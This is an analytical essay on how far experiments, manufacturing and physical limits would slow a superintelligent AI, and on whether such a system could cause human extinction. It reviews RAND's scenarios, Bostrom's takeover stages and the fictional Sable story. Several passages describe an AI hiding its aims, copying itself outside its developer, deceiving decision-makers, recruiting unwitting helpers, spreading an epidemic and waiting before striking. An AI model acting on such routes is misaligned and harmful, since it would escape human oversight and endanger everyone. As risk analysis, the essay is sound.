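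Developers can make a model more likely to succeed by starting with easier problems or showing it how people do the work. Patel says that, for each skill, companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write example solutions and marking schemes, and that a model may then try a single task hundreds or thousands of times. Learning this way is slow and expensive, and it doesn't work for skills that no expert has.

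If the verifier accepts bad answers, training makes the model better at producing them. A system can practise proofs continuously, but it can't practise predicting how a new drug affects the liver until somebody has measured the effect.

A simulator helps only as far as its builders already understand what they are simulating. A machine could observe titotal's computer-generated apple falling a billion times and come to predict its fall perfectly without learning anything about gravity.

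## How far experiments and manufacturing slow a fast mind

A system that can't get an answer from existing data or a simulator has to run an experiment. Thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster or parcels arrive sooner. The delay depends on how much of the project is spent waiting, and on whether a better mind could find ways to wait less.

### Amdahl's law and a shopping trip

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a larger team can speed up a job, also applies to faster thinking. If a share $p$ of a project's time speeds up by a factor of $s$ and the rest stays the same, the whole project goes

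$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a three-hour shopping trip. Two of the hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is 2.5 times as fast as before. Since the hour in the shop remains, no vehicle could ever make the trip more than three times as fast.

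The table applies the formula to research at two speed-ups. One is a factor of 43, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultrafast mode, and the other is the factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares think possible.

| Share of project spent waiting | Thinking 43 times as fast | Thinking 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast overall | 2 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 30 | 99 |

If waiting takes up at least a tenth of a project, a machine as fast as the best of 2026 already gets most of the possible benefit of speed.

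The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, however. Suppose a project takes $W$ weeks of thinking and $n$ rounds of experiments, each lasting $d$ weeks and depending on the one before. With thinking $s$ times as fast, it takes

$$T = \frac{W}{s} + nd$$

weeks. With 40 weeks of thinking and 20 rounds of two weeks each, a person would need 80 weeks. Instant thinking would halve that. A system that also needed only five rounds, each lasting one week, would finish in five weeks, or 16 times as fast as the person. Once thinking is quick, nearly all further gains have to come from fewer or shorter rounds.

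### Fewer and better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares think a very capable system would find many ways to spend less time waiting. It might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It could run several experiments at once and separate their combined results afterwards, which is worthwhile when thinking takes less time than testing. It could also prepare for every likely answer and skip the test. They write that engineers did this with GPS satellites, which carried one clock program that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

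Many quick, unreliable tests can sometimes replace a slow, reliable one. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 21 independent tests is right about 97 per cent of the time. This works only if the tests make different mistakes. Cells in a dish have no liver, so repeating a test on them won't show what the liver would do to a drug.

Engineers already adapt in this way when experiments are expensive. Programmers often release software that doesn't quite work and then fix it, because they can easily try again. The designers of a space probe can't do that, so they plan for years and pack the probe with instruments that they can later use for experiments nobody had thought of at launch.

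Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Its researchers kept improving their methods and equipment, and mapped most of the genome in the final two years. These improvements removed a bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years. A faster thinker could have designed the better machines sooner, but somebody would still have had to build them and get them to work.

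Some delays are much harder to avoid. If a doctor wants to know whether a treatment prevents a disease from returning within five years, the direct test takes five years. A researcher might find something in the blood after a month that predicts the result, but she can confirm that it does only with patients whose five-year results are already available.

### Molecular manufacturing within a week

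In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described how a fast mind might do without slow human factories. Its goal would be *molecular manufacturing*, building things by putting molecules in exact positions. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine of this kind that might fit on a desk. Supplied with electricity and cooling, it would turn simple chemicals such as natural gas or propane into large products with every atom in its intended place.

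In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first works out how proteins fold so that it can design proteins that work together on particular jobs. It orders them from commercial laboratories, some of which already promised delivery within 72 hours, and gets somebody to mix them. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that follows instructions to build better machines, until the AI has equipment that works as fast as it thinks. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding.

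Yudkowsky chose a week for his story because of the deliveries in it. In that week, a mind a million times as fast as a person's would have about 19,000 years of thinking time. At 43 times human speed, it would have about ten months. Yudkowsky presented the story as only the best route he could think of, and expected a smarter mind with that much time to find a better one.

Besides speed, the story depends on the system being able to predict how proteins fold, its designs working the first time, and the parts assembling themselves into a working machine.

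AlphaFold has largely met the first requirement for single proteins of the kinds found in nature. But Forethought notes that it mainly predicts a protein's final shape. It doesn't explain how the protein folds into that shape, and experiments can still reveal more about the properties that determine what a protein does. A machine made of many proteins also depends on how they move and interact.

The second requirement is closer than it was in 2008, but nobody has met it in general. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) designed small proteins to stick to chosen targets. Between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs worked, depending on the target, without the usual rounds of laboratory improvement. Sticking to a target is a simple job, however. A machine that needed ten designed parts, each with an even chance of working, would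 work about once in 1,000 attempts.

Ordering ten versions of every part would raise the chance of having at least one working version of each to about 99 per cent. But somebody would then have to test them to find out which worked, which would add another round and probably another week.

Biochemists have partly met the third requirement. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022), Courbet and colleagues designed proteins that assembled into a ring around an axle. The ring could apparently settle in several positions on the axle, as a rotor would, but it had no fuel to drive it in one direction. Nobody has yet made a designed protein machine that accepts instructions and builds other machines, so the later steps of Yudkowsky's story remain speculative.

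### The attempt to build with diamond

In a later version of the story, the protein machines build much tougher machines out of *diamondoid*, a loose term for diamond-like materials. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal, who works on simulations at this scale, examined scientists' attempts to build with such materials.

The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. They planned to place individual atoms on a diamond surface, then assemble complicated structures, then assemble many of them at once. They hoped to finish these steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

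Nearly all the work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that picks up a pair of carbon atoms, sets it on diamond and withdraws. Releasing the pair is difficult because nothing simply rests in place at this scale, so the tool has to bond to the pair and then break the bond. It takes less energy for the pair to come away with the tool than to stay on the diamond. The best design failed in four out of five simulated attempts, although it worked every time in a later, more detailed simulation. The first paper also found that two of the tools would fuse if they met.

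Only one experimental group took part, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope's fine tip kept losing its shape against the hard diamond, and each time the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal to reshape it. Since they could not see the atoms clearly, they could not have told whether they had placed any correctly. They then turned to silicon, on which they flipped a tiny mechanical switch.

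titotal guesses that machines of this kind are at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if they are possible at all. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of that work consists of waiting that nobody can avoid, even an infinitely fast mind would need six years. If the share is one hundredth, it would need about seven months.

### Chemistry without experiments

An AI could avoid these laboratory troubles if it could simulate the chemistry exactly. Physicists know the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter, but titotal argues that it is far too hard to solve exactly, and that the usual approximations require a lot of computation for large systems.

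Suppose a computer divides space into ten points in each direction, so that each electron has 1,000 possible positions. Directly describing 28 electrons, the number in the repeating unit of a salt crystal, would take $1{,}000^{28} = 10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a million times the capacity could include only two more electrons.

Approximations do much better. In a common one, the work grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a million times as much computing power can handle 100 times as many electrons. With a more accurate method, in which the work grows with the fourth power, it could handle about 32 times as many. But approximations can be wrong without giving any sign of it. Atoms on real surfaces sometimes rearrange in ways that approximate simulations fail to predict, and a chemist may not learn that her simulation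 left out something important until she does the experiment.

One of titotal's readers replied that protein folding is also intractable in the worst case, yet AlphaFold makes useful predictions. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had taken about 50 years to measure. Nobody has comparable measurements of tools placing atoms on diamond, so an AI system that needed them would have to produce them.

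The same reader objected that most of titotal's evidence is about the difficulties of human researchers. The reader wanted an argument from physics that a superintelligence could not build such machines, for example that the necessary bonds take more energy than a tiny machine could store. That standard is too demanding, because it would require critics to accept every technology that nobody has proved impossible. But ten months' work by one small group is weak evidence about what a far more capable mind could do in several years.

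Another reader suggested that engineers could combine the chemistry of living things with industrial materials instead of placing atoms on diamond one by one. titotal sees promise in DNA devices, which already exist, but doubts that they would solve the problem of tools sticking together.

Readers also disagreed about how much the argument depends on molecular manufacturing. One thought it essential to the scenario in which everyone dies without warning, because a system that still needed human supply chains would have to prepare for longer and more visibly. Another replied that Yudkowsky often says his case doesn't depend on it. Both may be right, since a system without it might still be dangerous but would have more trouble acting quickly and in secret.

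### Automated laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Existing laboratories offer better evidence on how long a round of experiments takes when machines do most of the work. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025) let software choose changes to two enzymes while robots made and tested the new versions. In *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) searched for a cheaper catalyst for a type of fuel cell.

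*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposed existing drugs as treatments for a common cause of blindness and analysed the results of laboratory tests. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 chose mixtures for producing a harmless fluorescent protein, and Ginkgo's robots tested over 36,000 of them.

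| Project | Rounds and time | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | four rounds in four weeks | enzymes 16 and 26 times as active | chose the enzymes and the test |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 3,500 tests in three months | 9.3 times the power per dollar of pure palladium | set the goal and fixed faults |
| Robin | two rounds of candidates; 2.5 months for the whole project | a promising drug in tests on cells | did all the laboratory work |
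| OpenAI and Ginkgo | six rounds | 40 per cent lower cost | prepared and loaded materials, supervised |

These are large improvements for a few weeks or months of work. Singh and colleagues made fewer than 500 versions of each enzyme, a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so their software was clearly guiding the search. Access to information helped too. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 took three rounds and two months to beat the previous record once it could use the web and read relevant papers.

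Each round took about a week for the enzymes and nearly three weeks for the mixtures in OpenAI's account. Most of that time presumably went on making and testing things, so a faster model would not have saved much of it. At the pace of the enzyme project, Yudkowsky's week would allow about one round, so a plan on that schedule would have to work with almost no correction.

Better equipment can shorten each round of experiments. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes a new laboratory that makes tiny light-emitting crystals. Earlier machines of this type mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and then measured the product. The new one keeps changing the mixture as it flows past the instruments, and measures it about every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the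 same time, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. People devised this improvement, and an AI system might find others.

In all these cases the system had a single clear quantity to improve, and the equipment for measuring it already existed. Where results are harder to interpret, automation can mislead. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in California reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The robots had done the syntheses quickly, but the software that checked the results had often mistaken known compounds for new ones.

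### Factories and robots

After a successful experiment, somebody still has to make the product in quantity. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect AI to bring about an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build the factories that build more robots. Human labour has always limited this growth, because more machines needed more people to run them. If robots could replace nearly all of those workers, output could keep doubling, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think each doubling might take a few years or even a few months.

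Factories now make an estimated 10,000 humanoid robots a year. The price of solar panels fell by 20 per cent each time the total ever made doubled. If robot prices fall at the same rate, a 100,000-fold increase in the total ever made would cut the price of a robot to about 2.5 per cent of today's. Factories would then be making about a billion robots a year.

But a 100,000-fold increase takes nearly 17 doublings. That would take nearly 17 years at one doubling a year, lasting into the 2040s, or about four years at one every three months. The start would probably be the slowest part, since people would have to build the first capable robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

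A system that needed a modest amount of equipment could avoid most of this delay by paying existing factories to make it. Production would then be limited to the speed of human workers, and the orders would leave records.

### How much faster would progress be overall?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicts that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

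Amodei lists five things that would hold the system back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks a clever system could get around many of these in time, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests.

He is optimistic about biology because he thinks that with many more talented researchers, major discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could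 use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example suggests that ideas were scarcer than experiments, though it was chosen with hindsight. In the 1980s, biologists knew about thousands of other odd features of bacteria, most of which have not led to anything comparable, and a better mind would have had to pick out the right one.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, objects that he gives no reason why AI would stop improving near the level of the best humans. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will probably continue to get smarter quickly, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. The footnote leaves open how soon those limits would apply. A smarter system might need far fewer rounds of experiments than the system he describes.

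Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Amodei expected such systems within a year or two. It also quotes him as writing that, if the trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. These forecasts are about when the systems will arrive, so his reasons for expecting experiments to slow them down would still apply.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect at least a century of technological progress in a decade once AI matches human researchers. They use a formula like the one for AI software, but with physical inputs added:

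$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha\,(C^{0.7}P^{0.3})^{0.75}A^{-2.4}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $C$ is the amount of thinking that goes into research, $P$ is the amount of physical work and equipment, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If thinking were the only input, it would have to increase about 22-fold for progress to be ten times as fast. If the physical inputs stay the same, thinking has to increase 80-fold ($80^{0.7 \times 0.75} \approx 10$). Keeping up that pace for ten years requires a roughly 7,000-fold increase as ideas get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade, which is far more than enough.

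However, this formula assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a less favourable version, in which additional researchers have less and less to do while they wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear". The forecast depends heavily on which version is closer to the truth, and there is little evidence about which one is.

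They also argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to make up, on average, for little progress in particle physics or medicine. That supports their forecast, but it doesn't help a planner whose plan depends on a slow field.

The average pace of progress can rise without any single project getting faster. If every new drug takes ten years to develop, a company that starts ten times as many will eventually release ten times as many a year, but the first will still take ten years. A decade could therefore bring a century of progress even if individual projects still take years. A plan to overpower humanity would be a single project, so its slowest necessary step matters more than the average pace.

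Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the study by Stroebl and colleagues, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three stages, each with its own limits: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it, rather than just replace the steam engine with an electric motor.

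Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will have to learn a lot from real use. Much practical knowledge isn't written down, and where mistakes are dangerous, developers have to move gradually. Self-driving cars, for example, became reliable only after companies spent years testing them on real roads.

Their historical evidence is strong for technologies that people choose to adopt. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The American drug regulator held its key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the manufacturer announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice.

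But a system acting on its own plan would not need millions of businesses to reorganise, and it could ignore rules that slow others down. Adoption would delay it only where the plan relied on other people's cooperation, or on robots and equipment that were not yet common. The need to learn from real use is harder to avoid, because a system that has never run a factory or a laboratory would make beginner's mistakes too. It could correct some of them within seconds, but others would ruin a batch of materials and delay it by another week.

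## From a plan to human extinction

Wars and epidemics have killed tens of millions of people at a time, but none has come close to killing everyone. To do that, a plan would have to work on remote islands and in Antarctic research stations as well as in cities, and against people who knew what was happening and were trying to survive. If an AI carried out the plan, it would also have to maintain its own electricity supply without human engineers.

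### Why killing everyone is so hard

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave more than 800,000 survivors. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 2,000, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one person in about four million. The minimum number of survivors needed for recovery is uncertain, because 2,000 people in one valley could rebuild more easily than 2,000 scattered over six continents.

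Many of the last survivors would be people who had cut themselves off from outside contact. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, a ship brought the disease to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa closed its harbours, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. A virus can't seek out isolated communities by itself, so an AI system trying to kill everyone would have to go after them separately.

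The human species has also lasted a long time. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to put a limit on the risk from natural causes. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 every year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been

$$e^{-200{,}000/14{,}000} \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. But the record covers asteroids and volcanoes, not machines. As ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, an event that killed everyone would have to be either historically very improbable or entirely new, so any estimate is deeply uncertain.

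Unlike a volcano, an AI system depends on hardware that needs power, cooling and repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. But not every fault destroys a chip, and a system with plenty of chips could keep running for years. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity is the more urgent problem, since most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks if nobody ran them. A system could prepare by acquiring solar panels and batteries, but somebody or something would have to install and maintain them.

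### RAND's three scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer et al., 2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It defines extinction as the death of every person, and considers only whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try. For nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet, the report examines what extinction would require and what obstacles an AI would face.

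Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together have just over 12,000 warheads. According to Vermeer, that is too few to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation. Even if the explosions set fire to the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The result would be the worst disaster in history, but some people would probably survive.

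The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three scenarios from the RAND report in which AI leads to nuclear war. A government could give an AI a part in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control without permission. In a separate analysis, RAND judges that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to calm crises and nuclear weapons deter attack.

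But calming a crisis takes time. Forethought imagines the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 happening ten times as fast. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

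RAND's team was less sure about pathogens. It could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule that out. An AI would need human helpers or very capable robots to carry out a long series of physical steps. It would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. By that point, the team argues, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would almost certainly have shut down.

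Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

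An operation of that size would be very hard to hide. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of one banned industrial gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The RAND scenario needs more than 10,000 times that amount. Factories leak, so monitoring stations would probably detect the project long before it was finished, though governments would still have to agree to stop it.

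The report also considers combinations of catastrophes. A disease could kill a somewhat smaller share of people and still lead to extinction if another attack followed, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Counting the survivors of each scenario separately therefore makes extinction look somewhat harder than it is.

RAND concludes that an AI would need four things in any of these scenarios: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident. Yet he opposes stopping AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain harm. He would rather see fewer nuclear weapons, tighter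 limits on heat-trapping gases and better pandemic surveillance.

The requirements for physical control and maintenance are convincing, but the one about objectives is too strict. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests and draining wetlands, usually without meaning to. A machine that covered the Earth with power stations and factories could kill everyone in the same way. RAND's three scenarios omit this possibility because each begins with an attack on a world that people still control.

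### Taking control before killing anyone

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that people who seize power usually break resistance and seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands surrendered. The country had about nine million inhabitants, so roughly one in 8,000 had died in the bombing. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and with no deadline.

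The bombing was only part of the reason for the surrender. German troops had already overrun much of the country, and the Dutch could expect most of their population to survive an occupation. Germany then needed soldiers and Dutch officials to govern the country, and it lost control after five years. An AI would need an equivalent of that army. But the reply is right that control changes the problem, since a ruler doesn't have to hide its factories from inspectors or act before others develop a vaccine.

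Bostrom's takeover scenario follows this order too. *Superintelligence 8*, another guide for the reading group on his book, summarises it in four stages. Researchers first build a seed AI that gradually gets better at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. Next, it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, pretending to cooperate and escaping from human control if it needs to. Finally, when it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it carries out the plan openly.

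During this process the system acquires what Bostrom calls *superpowers*, including hacking, strategy, social manipulation, technological research and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. To have the hacking superpower, for example, a system would have to outdo all the world's security experts working together with their own AI tools. That is much easier if one system gets far ahead of the others, as Bostrom's scenario assumes.

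*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a fictional company that trains an AI called Sable. During training, Sable develops aims of its own and learns to hide them. It copies itself onto computers outside the company, then acquires money and human helpers, most of whom don't know what they are working for. It later weakens humanity with an epidemic while making itself essential for treating the victims, so people give it more computers and let robots take over more of the work. Eventually Sable becomes far more intelligent and develops technologies such as molecular manufacturing, and people die as it uses up the planet.

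Yudkowsky and Soares answer the maintenance problem by having Sable keep people alive for as long as it needs them to run power stations and make chips. This makes their story more plausible than one in which everyone dies almost immediately, but each year that Sable needs human workers is another year in which they could find out what it is doing.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that waiting would suit a machine that doesn't age. It could behave well until people relied on it completely. But waiting is also risky, because developers replace their leading models within a year or two, and a rival system with different goals might appear in the meantime. A system would have good reason to wait only if it expected its position to improve faster than everyone else's.

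Reviewers of the book argued mostly about the beginning of the story. In his 2025 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who shares many of Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, complained that Sable gains its abilities through a sudden leap in technique. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the whole case depends on such leaps and that the book hardly defends them. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they face a stronger one.

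Max Harms, a colleague of the two authors, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't require a leap. Even if progress is gradual, he argues, some system will be the first that is able to take over, and methods that worked on earlier, weaker systems may fail on it. Steven Adler, in a favourable review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that engineers who lose a spacecraft can pay for another attempt, but according to the book a failure to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

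Gradual progress makes it less likely that people will reach the first dangerous moment without warning, though Harms is right that it doesn't remove that moment. In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing got into real computer systems outside their tests, so people could learn from this before a superintelligence existed.

Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as one illustration and expect real events to differ. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do without knowing where each molecule will go.

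### Expecting to lose without knowing how

Yudkowsky defended forecasts of this kind in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Someone who plays chess against Kasparov can be confident that she will lose, even though she can't predict his next move. Anyone who could always predict his moves would play as well as he does. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a local driver will take, but expects to arrive.

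Bostrom also infers the outcome from a superintelligence's abilities. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes him as drawing his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means" that a superintelligence would adopt. He limits his conclusion to cases where the system has no intellectual equals and people have not set up effective safety measures in advance.

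The inference is sound in chess because the armies are equal and Kasparov's record is long. It fails in noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw against anyone. More generally, the chance that the stronger player wins is

$$P(\text{win}) = P(E) \times P(F \mid E)$$

where $E$ means that some plan would beat this opponent from this starting position, and $F$ means that the player finds the plan and carries it out. Greater intelligence raises $P(F \mid E)$ towards 1. It does nothing for $P(E)$, which depends on the position and on how well the opponent defends.

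Yudkowsky thinks $P(E)$ is close to 1 for a superintelligence facing humanity, because the number of possible plans is enormous and people have examined very few of them. There is some historical support for this view. A general in 1900 who listed every way to destroy a city in a second would have left out the atomic bomb. But by 1900 people had also spent centuries trying to invent a perpetual-motion machine, which no amount of intelligence could have produced. People's failure to name a winning plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and it is certainly not evidence that one does.

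This reasoning also applies to defence. People helped by powerful AI systems might find countermeasures that nobody can name today. Those who expect humanity to lose must therefore explain why the attacker would have the better system, or why attacking is easier than defending.

Critics complain that an argument without a specific plan is untestable, because whenever RAND rules out one method, a defender can reply that a superintelligence would use another. The Existential Risk Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations can do little to prove or disprove it, which it considers an inherently frustrating part of the subject. It also accuses RAND of trying to guess what something much smarter than RAND's researchers would do.

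Nobody can run the full experiment, but parts of the argument are testable, as long as its defenders accept that some results would count against it. If AI systems far surpassed people at hacking, planning and persuasion, yet kept losing realistic exercises to human teams with more equipment and better access, that would be good evidence that skill does not make up for a weak starting position. The argument would look stronger if the systems kept winning from worse and worse positions.

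### Playing without a knight

Chess provides a simple test of how much skill can make up for missing resources, because the stronger player can start without some pieces. In 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the program Komodo, which had a different small handicap in each, such as a missing pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost one.

A larger handicap changed the result. In 2020 Komodo gave another grandmaster, David Smerdon, a knight in every game, and he won the match 5–1. On the Elo scale, a player who scores a share $S$ of the points performs

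$$400\log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S}$$

points above the opponent. With $S = 5/6$, that is about 280 points. Smerdon had a rating of around 2,500, so Komodo without its knight played roughly like a strong amateur at 2,200. With all its pieces, its rating was above 3,000. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, but the knight clearly cost Komodo most of its advantage.

The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, then trained a version to play without one of its knights. It learned to keep the position complicated and rely on its opponents' mistakes. In games with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move, it beat the grandmasters Awonder Liang and Anish Giri by wide margins. Liang did much better when he had more time. A similar version that plays without its queen, the strongest piece, can beat many amateurs in fast games, though a grandmaster with time to think should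 win easily.

So skill can replace a large but limited amount of material, and how much depends on the opponent's strength and the time available. Even a perfect player can't win with only a king, because the rules make checkmate impossible. Time matters for a machine that thinks much faster than people, since its opponents would always be short of time in a fast-moving crisis. But they have time to think when a plan has to wait months for factories.

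War and politics differ from chess in ways that help both sides. Chess players can't hide their pieces, but a system could conceal its preparations and people could conceal their defences. The rules of chess don't let a player disable the opponent, but people can cut the power to a data centre. The system may also have blind spots like those of the Go programs, and it can't play millions of practice games against real governments.

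Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, so an AI with little equipment of its own might gain power by making allies. Daniel Kokotajlo discusses historical examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. When he besieged the Aztec capital two years later, tens of thousands of local allies fought with him, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders.

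Cortés also had steel, horses and guns from the start, and the Aztecs' enemies had their own reasons to fight them. His victory is better evidence that a small force can exploit existing divisions than that cleverness alone can win a war. The conquest also fell far short of extinction, and more than a million people in Mexico still speak the Aztecs' language.

### Short-term skill and long-term strategy

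In *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to far surpass people at tasks with short-term goals and quick feedback, such as writing a program or designing a molecule. They argue that extra calculation helps much less with long-term strategy, because the world is chaotic and hard to predict. A company or government that used AI systems with short-term goals as tools might therefore compete on fairly equal terms with an AI that had long-term plans of its own.

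Evidence about human leaders gives some support to the view that raw reasoning power is not decisive in strategy. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used Swedish men's scores on military service tests and found that the median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, which is good but far from exceptional. If raw reasoning power were decisive in business strategy, companies run by the cleverest people should have pushed the others out.

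However, the comparison covers only a narrow range of ability. Being in the top 1 per cent may give a manager little advantage over one in the top 17 per cent, but we can't infer from this how either would do against something that differs from them as much as they differ from a chimpanzee. Boards also choose leaders for confidence, contacts and skill with people, some of which an AI might have too.

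Results since 2022 weaken the claim that humans have a strong advantage over AI in strategy. Meta's program Cicero, published the same month as Barak and Edelman's essay, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. In an online league with human players, it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) later found that Cicero owed its success more to strategy than to persuading people. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a small map, so it is much simpler than real diplomacy.

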